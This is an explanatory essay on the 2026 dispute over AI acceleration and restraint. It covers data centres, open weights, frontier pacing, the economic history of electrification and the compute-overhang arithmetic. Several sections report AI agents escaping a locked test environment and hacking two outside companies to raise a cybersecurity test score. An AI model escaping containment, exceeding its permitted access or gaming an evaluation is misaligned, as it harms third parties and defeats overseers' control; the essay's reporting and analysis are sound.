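# Accelerating or restraining AI: the dispute over compute, data centres and open weights

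## What do accelerationists and advocates of restraint disagree about?

In AI policy, accelerationism is the view that companies and governments should develop and spread AI as fast as possible, with few restrictions. Restraint means any policy that slows, stops or sets conditions on the development of the most capable systems. People have debated the two for several years, and in 2026 the debate became practical because companies and governments had to decide how many data centres to build, whether to let anyone download a powerful AI model, and whether the leading laboratories should slow down.

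How much good people expect from AI is a poor guide to which side they take. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicts in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI will have perhaps ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, yet he wants outside testers to examine the strongest models before release. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but he also asks his industry to slow down. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump also expects AI to outdo the Industrial Revolution and has vowed not to "stifle" it.

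Accelerationists and advocates of restraint disagree about what could go wrong. Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, a survey of the statements that technology executives published in July 2026, sorts the executives by what they fear. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fear a small group of gatekeepers, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that dangerous capabilities will spread faster than companies or governments can contain them.

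One incident that month added to both fears. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, concluded that the industry might have to pace itself so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Zuckerberg argued instead, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, that widely available open models should be common because Hugging Face had used them to patch its systems.

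### The terms

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learns during training. A large model has many billions of them, and anyone who has the file containing them can run and alter the model. To train a model, the developer runs text, images, code and practice problems through it, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. OpenAI paused training for a time after its agents broke out in July.

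Inference means running a finished model for users, as when ChatGPT writes a reply. The model's weights stay fixed during inference. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model, so companies work hard to make it cheap. Willison (2026) mentions in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI had its own model Sol cut the company's end-to-end serving costs by 20%.

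Both kinds of work need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, such as the large one Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Engineers often describe a data centre's size by the electrical power it draws, measured in gigawatts.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People reach a closed model only through its developer's service, and its weights never leave the vendor's infrastructure, as AI News explains. Meta has both. In August 2026 it announced Muse Glimmer, an open model that runs on a personal computer, together with developer access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, as Fortune (2026) reported. Meta can watch how developers use Spark, refuse some requests and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy of Glimmer on a stranger's laptop. (Zuckerberg and many others write "open source" for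 open weights. Strictly, open-source AI would also come with the training code and details of the data, which few companies publish.)

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability so far. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached that level in the summer of 2026, and Moonshot published its weights, so a model can be both open and at the frontier. The term is awkward to write into law because frontier models stop being frontier models as better ones arrive. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations used in training. Hassabis would use scores on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests, that a new standards body would keep up to date. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, so a compute threshold can identify a frontier model early, but it misses a model that reaches the same ability with less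 computation. Benchmarks would identify that model, but only after it has been built.

### Three separate choices

Calls for speed or caution usually arrive as a package. Inside the package are three choices, and a person can answer each differently:

- How much compute to build. This takes in planning permission, power supply and export controls, the rules on which countries may buy advanced chips.
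- Who may hold the weights of powerful models: the developer alone, a vetted group, or anybody with an internet connection.
- How fast the frontier should move, meaning how soon laboratories train and release something more capable than anything before it.

Building more compute need not speed up frontier AI, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for a hospital. Someone can therefore consistently want many data centres and slower frontier progress. Zuckerberg's case for building depends on dividing compute between these uses. He wants the industry to build so much that most of it can serve people's own goals, with enough left for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He also warns that a self-improving system might get 100 times more intelligence from each gigawatt. If he is right, a modest share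 of the world's chips could advance the frontier a long way, and we could infer little about the pace of progress from the total amount of compute.

Speed and openness are also separate questions. A laboratory could develop models quickly and keep all the weights private, which Zuckerberg regards as the most dangerous course, or it could hold back its next model and publish the weights of the last one.

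The choices also differ in how easily they can be reversed. An owner can leave a data centre idle or put it to other work. A laboratory can restart a paused training run, though it may have lost ground to a rival. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of strangers have copied, as Microsoft's open-weights letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes. That is some reason to be stricter about frontier weights than about data centres. Releasing weights also affects how well a slowdown would work, because one that binds laboratories may do little about people who already hold a frontier model and go on training it with whatever compute they have.

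### The camps

The debate has more than two sides. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), broadcast by NPR in the United States, describes a range of factions. Six groups hold most of the positions on compute, weights and pace.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as an online movement in 2022. Its name mocks effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had funded much of the early work on AI risk. Its best-known writer, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos". In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, known for his work on early web browsers, put this outlook in writing in the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wanted intelligence and energy to increase each other without limit. He argued on moral grounds that AI will save lives, so anyone who slows it down causes deaths. He named "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the ideas he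 opposed. A Prospect column soon afterwards quoted his charge that such thinking amounts to a wish "for fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death".

Weeks after the manifesto appeared, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days. Many saw the quarrel as one between accelerationists and "doomers", people who believe that AI could destroy humanity. Prospect's columnist criticised both groups, citing the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace them to one family of ideas about humanity's far future. The columnist argued that existing harms, such as biased systems in criminal justice, deserved the attention instead. People still raise that objection, but it does not settle any of the three choices. The manifesto is now mostly of historical interest, though Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, is still involved in the dispute and signed the open-weights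 letter in 2026.

The chip and platform companies make a more practical case, and they have a financial interest in it. Shepard (2026) points out that open models could widen the use of AI around the world and so raise Nvidia's chip sales. Lichtenberg (2026) considers Huang's position on openness closer to Beijing's framing than to that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. Zuckerberg's position has shifted. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, which Nolan (2025) took as a possible retreat. A year later Zuckerberg called restrictions on open models a mistake, but Meta opened the weaker of the two models it announced that August.

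The Trump administration mostly favours speed. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models for a voluntary 30-day review, cut from 90 days in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). But officials worried about cyberattacks improvised regulation twice that summer, first for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By July, the administration's continued support for open weights was uncertain enough that TechRadar read the open-weights letter as an attempt to pre-empt a clampdown.

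Amodei, Altman and Hassabis lead frontier AI laboratories and want some control over the pace of development. By mid-July all three supported outside testing before release, under an American-led body that could limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. Amodei and Altman went further in September and agreed that development should slow. This side also has commercial interests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse him of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit his own company. Both sides stand to profit from their own advice, so the profit motive is a weak reason to discount either.

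Others think slowing the AI race is not enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international treaty that would halt it and place large collections of chips under monitoring. Some of their allies would accept less than a halt.

Local opponents of data centres have different concerns. Their opposition is grassroots and bipartisan, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Zuckerberg's promises to host communities about electricity prices, water and well-paid jobs suggest what they complain about. People can worry about their electricity bills without taking a position on open weights.

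| Camp | Compute | Weights | Pace of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists and Andreessen | Build without limit, with energy to match | Open: Andreessen's firm signed the 2026 letter | As fast as possible |
| Chip and platform companies (Huang, Zuckerberg) | Build faster. Zuckerberg would keep export controls on chips | Open. Zuckerberg would also leave foreign open models unrestricted | Zuckerberg opposes delays to American releases, even of a month, with exceptions when the US lead is long |
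| Trump administration | Build quickly | Encouraged open models in 2025; less clear by mid-2026 | Voluntary reviews and self-policing |
| Laboratory leaders who favour pacing (Amodei, Altman, Hassabis) | Keep building. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips for China | Divided. OpenAI and Google signed the open-weights letter and Anthropic did not. Hassabis would test open and closed frontier models alike | Slower, or at least with a working brake, through coordination among laboratories and government |
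| Those who want frontier work stopped | Cap and monitor large collections of chips | No new frontier models, so none to release | Stop |
| Local opponents of data centres | Block sites or attach conditions; some want a moratorium, a temporary legal ban | No common position | No common position |

These camps can't be ranked on a single scale from fast to slow. Local opponents take the strictest position on data centre construction but have no shared view on the other issues. Amodei wants frontier AI development to slow down, yet he does not call for a ban on open weights.

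Individual companies are even harder to place. OpenAI was not among the 25 companies and groups that published the open-weights letter on 24 July, but it signed soon afterwards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then signed the pacing letter of 28 July, in which laboratory employees asked the US government to help create the means to slow AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that OpenAI endorsed that letter as a company. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed it, according to Fortune (2026), and the letter came out on the same day as a newspaper article in which Zuckerberg argued for spreading AI widely. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, backed open weights, and Musk later agreed with Amodei that development should slow. Hugging Face and Modal, the two companies that OpenAI's agents had hacked, both signed the open-weights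 letter.

OpenAI's two endorsements are consistent, because a company can want ordinary models to circulate freely and the most advanced ones to arrive more slowly. But the endorsements commit it to little. TechRadar found the open-weights letter general enough to support several readings, and the pacing letter's signatories asked for the tools to slow down without asking anyone to use them yet. The models a laboratory trains and releases are better evidence of its position than the letters it signs. In September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, and that both were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

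### The public statements of July to October 2026

Most of these positions come from a few months of letters, essays and agreements.

- 14 July: Hassabis proposes a standards body, with industry funding and federal oversight, to test frontier models before release.
- 24 July: Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others publish the open-weights letter, which has more than 270 signatories by 3 August.
- 27 July: Anthropic replies with "Our position on open-weights models".
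- 28 July: Zuckerberg argues for wide access to "superintelligence" in the Wall Street Journal, as Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports.
- 28 July: Employees of the leading laboratories publish the pacing letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 names by the count in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* and 1,324 by 2 August.
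- 4 August: Leading AI companies agree at the White House to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, which the administration does not plan to publish, according to Fortune (2026).
- 10 August: Zuckerberg sets out his full case in "The Future is for Everyone".
- 3 September: The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws call recent incidents a "warning shot" in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).
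- 12 September: Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Musk soon agree with him, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports.
- 29 September: Trump and the leaders of six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls.
- By 13 October: Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI, has launched, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report.

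## Does being a general-purpose technology mean AI should be spread quickly?

One of the main economic arguments for speed is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term its standard definition in 1995. A general-purpose technology has three marks:

- People use it across most of the economy.
- It keeps improving long after its invention.
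- It prompts further inventions in the industries that use it.

In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), the economic historians David and Wright quote Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example of the electric motor. The motor cut factories' energy costs a little, but its larger benefit was letting engineers design better factories.

AI plausibly has all three marks, but the label is loose. Economists have also applied it to lasers and to the factory system, and David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand". We can't infer much from the label about how large a technology's benefits will be or when they will arrive.

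### Why markets may invest too little

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that markets tend to underinvest in general-purpose technologies, because inventors and users each ignore the gains they create for the other. Suppose a chip maker could spend $100 million developing a chip that would be worth $90 million to hospitals and another $90 million to banks. The economy would gain $80 million overall. But if the maker can charge its customers only half of what they gain, it would take in $90 million, less than the chip's development cost, and so it drops the project.

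Users have a similar problem. A hospital that works out how to use a new chip pays the whole cost of doing so. Its orders encourage the chip maker to design a better chip, which also helps banks, but the hospital earns nothing from that benefit. So each waits for others to invest first. Governments can help by subsidising research, by helping users adapt, or by promising to buy, as the US military did in the early 1960s when it bought most of the first integrated circuits.

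The argument assumes that the technology mostly benefits outsiders. If it also harms them, companies will ignore that harm as well and may invest too much.

Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't settle whether its developers or its users need government help. Most of the capital in AI goes into developing models and building data centres. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives at American companies near the end of 2025 and found that the typical company rents AI by subscription. The median company with fewer than 500 workers expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger company $300,000. Developers may still be spending too little, but a government with limited money would probably do more good by helping users.

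### What happened with electricity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David answered in *Computer and Dynamo* with the history of the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Inventors had light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet History News Network recounts that an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

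Factory design explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. Builders stacked the floors around the engine and braced the walls to hold the shafts. Managers placed machines where the shafts could reach them, so materials often had to double back through the building.

At first, most owners who bought electric motors kept this layout. They used each motor to turn a shorter shaft that drove a group of machines, an arrangement called group drive. The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order the work was done. They could also stop one section for repairs while the rest kept running.

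Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to get these benefits. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914–17, when regional utilities with large central power stations brought the price down. Electricity supplied less than a tenth of the power in American factories in 1900, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. David and Wright measure the effect by total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined). This grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

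Electricity was only part of the cause of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than ten years before, so employers had a strong reason to get more from each worker. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that electricity accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth.

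Damron's study covers 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by about 10% compared with mills that did not. They didn't run more night shifts or make better cloth, and extra machinery and power explain little of the gain, so Damron attributes it to the reorganisation of work. Fully electrified mills also did better than partly electrified ones, although this may be because better-run mills were more likely to electrify fully. The best-paid workers in electrified mills got raises, but the lowest-paid did not.

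He also found that factories were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant or owned by corporations, which had more capital to spend.

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, found that American productivity growth tended to be lower in the eras of both electrification and information technology than at other times. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, concluded that a new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, organisations and laws, which usually take "decades, rather than years" to put in place. He added that good results along the way are not guaranteed.

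### Does national power come from inventing first?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies this history to great powers in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology fastest through its whole economy gains the most. Many scholars had assumed instead that a country rises by inventing first and dominating the newest industries. Technologies matter only once they reach users, as Ding explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, and electricity had potential users in almost every sector.

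One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding credits to its wide use of machine tools and its large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. Another is Japan, which led in important parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread further.

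If Ding is right, a government that wants national strength from AI would gain more by teaching many people to use it and helping small firms adopt it than by building the world's best model a few months before a rival. But there are only a handful of historical contests to judge by, and causation may partly run the other way, since fast-growing countries can afford to adopt new technology sooner. Ding's theory is also about economic strength built up over decades, so it may not apply to a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, which could give its owner an advantage long before the rest of the economy had learned to use it.

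### How far has AI spread?

The US Census Bureau has the longest regular series on business use of AI. Every two weeks it asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said they had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, use rose from 17.3% of businesses that month to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) gives a figure of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees.

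Short-run changes in this series can be misleading. In September 2025, a widely shared chart from the investment firm Apollo showed AI use slipping among large companies, but a year later their use was clearly rising.

Other surveys report much higher adoption. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks and a university to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms used AI. They attribute the more than tenfold difference in published estimates of adoption largely to timing, question wording and the choice of firms.

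Use is also light, with the executives in their survey using AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A company at that stage may resemble a factory that has attached an electric motor to its old shafts.

### Has it raised productivity?

AI helps with some tasks. Yotzov and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to ChatGPT made people more productive at writing, and a study that found large gains among customer-support agents at a software company. The effects on whole firms have been much smaller. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percent a year, while those in America expected 2.25%.

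Baslandze and colleagues got a somewhat more positive answer. Reports from the executives they surveyed imply that AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025, and that in 2026 it would add 1.6% at smaller companies and 2.4% at large ones. The executives' direct estimates of the productivity gain were higher than their revenue and staffing numbers implied. The researchers think revenue probably lags behind real improvements, as with earlier technologies. Executives may also overrate a tool they chose to buy.

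Both surveys rely on managers to judge what AI caused, and neither has a comparison group like Damron's unelectrified mills. They also closed by about January 2026, so they provide little evidence about the more capable agents released later that year.

National statistics are more recent but harder to interpret. According to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter, but only 0.3% in manufacturing. Over the full year it rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is well above the 0.8% a year that David reports for 1988 to 1996, and below the roughly 3.1% that his figures imply for 1950 to 1972. A boost of half a percentage point from AI could account for part of the 2.1%, but one year's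 total can't separate it from everything else that affects productivity.

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity over the next decade differ widely. Yotzov and colleagues contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add at most 0.66% to American total factor productivity over ten years, with the Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani, who expect generative AI to add 1.5 percentage points to labour productivity growth every year. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work. He took the savings from studies of early chatbots, so his estimate is probably too low for systems that can complete long tasks on their own.

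### Should we then build and open everything?

The theory and the history give good support for using existing models widely, but less for training new frontier models faster. When Baslandze and colleagues asked companies why they had not invested in AI, the main reasons were untrained staff, worries about privacy, and technology that seemed immature or uncertain. A new frontier model would not train staff, but it might address the concern about immaturity. An agent that can handle a whole job may also need less reorganisation around it, so slowing the frontier would delay some benefits to users. But pacing of the kind Amodei proposes would leave companies free to use every model already on the market, and most companies have barely begun to use them.

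Electrification is a better precedent for building compute. Factories switched to electricity in large numbers only after utilities had built big power stations and transmission lines. If companies use AI as much as their executives expect, they will need a lot of inference, and a shortage of chips would keep it expensive. This is a reason to build data centres that serve users.

Electrification is a mixed precedent for open weights. Most factories never needed to own a generator, and electrification sped up as central power stations overtook the plants that factories ran for themselves. A company that subscribes to a closed model buys AI much as those factories bought power. But state regulators oversaw the utilities' rates, and nobody does that for closed models. Competition from open models could help keep prices down instead. A company that worries about sending private data to a vendor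 could also run an open model on its own computers.

Openness about production methods helped them spread in the 1920s. Henry Ford's company deliberately publicised the engineering of its assembly line, and other manufacturers quickly copied it. Companies today could publish what they learn about organising work around AI without anyone releasing the weights of a frontier model.

### Electricity does not act on its own

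Unlike electricity, which does nothing until somebody connects a machine to it, AI agents choose their own steps towards a goal, as OpenAI's did when they hacked Hugging Face and Modal in July. Such incidents can harm people and companies that have no dealings with the developer. The more often they do, the weaker the argument that markets invest too little in AI.

Unlike dynamos, AI systems could also design better versions of themselves. With such recursive self-improvement, AI progress would depend much less on the number of human engineers. Self-improving systems could help companies reorganise, in which case the benefits might arrive in years instead of decades. Yotzov and colleagues themselves caution against forecasts that rest mainly on historical analogies, because some observers expect AI to change work faster than any earlier technology.

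The usual reply, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop in "AI as Normal Technology", is that bottlenecks in use slow any technology, however capable. A hospital still has to check that an AI system is safe, retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and connect the system to its old records. The adoption figures fit this reply so far. In October 2026, about three-quarters of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had not used AI in the previous two weeks.

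These bottlenecks delay the benefits more than the harms. To benefit from AI, a hospital has to change how hundreds of people work, while a criminal who wants to break into its network needs only a capable model and some skill. OpenAI's agents did not need the rest of the economy to reorganise first.

The reply also weakens the case for hurrying. If companies take decades to reorganise, a delay of a few months at the frontier costs the economy little. Accelerationists who argue that bottlenecks make AI manageable therefore can't also claim that every month of delay is very expensive. If AI can clear the bottlenecks quickly, delay costs the economy much more, but society also has less time to notice and correct mistakes. Economists have modelled this trade-off between faster growth and greater risk.

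## What is the case for building more compute?

Technology companies are building data centres in the expectation that customers will follow. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027 unless the industry seriously slows down. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. About $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to its cloud division and the rest to other parts of the business.

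According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI chips sold by early 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. That is about twice the average consumption of New York City. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports on an International Energy Agency study of 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts.

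Anthropic wants frontier development to slow down, but it is also one of the largest buyers of compute. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early November the company had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. It signed deals for 14.8 gigawatts in eleven months, according to the Chinese news report *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026). A filing on 10 November raised the spending total to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045 and $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so the coming year's payments would take all of it.

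American policy favours building fast. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed quicker environmental permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, more federal land for them, and a larger electricity grid. Trump signed an order the same day to speed up permits for large data centres. When he announced the White House accord in September 2026, he said communities should oppose data centres only if they want to end up "backwards and poor", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Many residents do oppose them, often because of their electricity bills.

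Supporters of the buildout make five main arguments, which vary a lot in strength.

### Scarce compute keeps prices high

A chip can serve only so many users at once. When demand exceeds supply, providers raise prices, limit usage or make customers wait. Meta, for example, plans to give everyone a free version of its AI and auction extra compute. Suppose it has enough compute to run 1,000 more agents and 1,500 customers each want one. The price will rise until 500 customers drop out, and students will probably drop out before banks do. If Meta adds enough compute for another 500 agents, all 1,500 customers get one and the price falls.

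There is good evidence that compute is in short supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply". Anthropic disclosed that compute on short contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute on multi-year ones, and gave this as the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. But short contracts cost more in many markets because the seller may struggle to find the next customer, so scarcity may explain only part of the difference in price.

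Spending more may not end the shortage quickly. The International Energy Agency found that power generation and grids were barely keeping up with data centres, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Greater efficiency can also ease the shortage. Meta expects to make its Muse agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which for a fixed amount of use would be like having ten times as many chips. But cheaper agents will attract more use, so Meta may still need just as much hardware.

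Building more compute can lower its price without giving more people control over it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, proposes common-carrier rules like those for telephone networks, which would require the owners to serve all customers on fair terms. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan instead proposed developing spot and forward markets for compute, like those for commodities, so that start-ups and academics could buy it without signing long contracts.

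The access argument does not depend on better models. Amodei told a conference in September that even if AI development froze, companies would be using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). If he is right, companies would have plenty of use for new data centres just to run existing models.

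### Training and experiments need it

Researchers at AI laboratories usually test an idea in small training runs, then try it at a larger scale only if it works. More chips let them test more ideas at once. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

But a single training run takes only a tiny part of the world's capacity. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 have computing capacity equal to about 12 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Together these sites could therefore do 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, in about six hours, although nobody could spread one training run across all of them.

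Laboratories could also get more compute without new construction. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute belongs to or serves others, and a rich laboratory can outbid the current users. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says better algorithms have recently improved models more than extra compute has, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

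New data centres would probably speed up research, but by less than their size suggests. Faster research appeals only to people who want frontier AI to advance more quickly. Advocates of restraint see it as a drawback of building.

### A lead in compute is a lead over China

The United States is well ahead of China in compute. China has three of the 60 or so sites in Liang's report. Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The national gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Epoch AI finds sites through satellite images and permits, and its database covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

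America's lead in compute has not put its companies far ahead in models, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's warning in August that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's leadership. If a month matters that much, having several times as much compute has put the United States only slightly ahead.

Compute may matter more for using models than for inventing them. If two countries have equally good models and one has ten times as many chips, that country can run ten times as many agents to design drugs, write software or look for weaknesses in the other's networks. The advantage would grow if AI systems took over most AI research, since the country with more chips would then have more researchers. These are decent reasons for the United States to keep its lead, by building more compute or through export controls on chips.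 But they don't establish how large the lead needs to be, and the United States may be far enough ahead in compute to spend a few months on safety work without losing its lead.

### Defence and safety research need it

A company can have AI agents search all of its code for flaws before criminals find them, and search again whenever the code changes or attackers get a better model. This may take more compute than an attack, which needs only one flaw. Laboratories can also use one model to monitor another. If a monitor needs a tenth as much compute as the agent it watches, monitoring 1,000 agents uses chips that could have run another 100, so managers will be tempted to skip monitoring when chips are short.

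The case for building more compute is weaker for safety research. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated from a search of 2021 papers that roughly one in a hundred AI papers were about safety. The share may well have risen since. But if compute were divided in that proportion, a laboratory would have to buy 100 new chips to give its safety researchers one. It could help them faster by reserving some of the chips it already has.

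Some safety researchers want stronger models to test their methods on, which would take more compute. Hobbhahn and Räuker considered building such models dangerous in itself and compared it to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

### Would a pause leave a compute overhang?

Opponents of a pause argue that it would only delay dangerous models, which would then arrive all at once. Their concern is a compute overhang, the unused capacity that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends.

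The possible size of the jump depends on chips and algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same level of ability a year later with about a sixth of the computation. Researchers multiply computing power by this efficiency to get "effective compute".

Suppose that the world's stock of chips doubles every year, and that governments ban the training of new frontier models for two years but allow everything else. The stock of chips grows 2 × 2 = 4 times, and efficiency grows 6 × 6 = 36 times. When the ban ends, laboratories have 4 × 36 = 144 times as much effective compute as when it began. The result changes if the ban covers more:

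| What continues during the two years | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | Effective compute at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and algorithm research | 4 times | 36 times | 144 times |
| Algorithm research only | None | 36 times | 36 times |
| Building only | 4 times | None | 4 times |
| Neither | None | None | Unchanged, so no overhang |

In this example, banning new data centres shrinks the overhang much less than halting algorithm research does. But a research halt would be much harder to enforce, because a new algorithm may be a few pages of code.

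The 144-fold increase is no larger than it would be without a pause, because effective compute growing twelvefold a year would reach the same level after two years. But a pause removes the intermediate models, so laboratories and the public lose the chance to learn from those models' failures before something much stronger arrives. In exchange, safety researchers get two more years to work on existing models. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much they can learn from them.

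Several of the example's assumptions are doubtful. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the stock of chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, faster than the example assumes. At that rate, the overhang would rise to about 390 times. But a pause would remove one of the main reasons to buy chips, so construction would probably slow.

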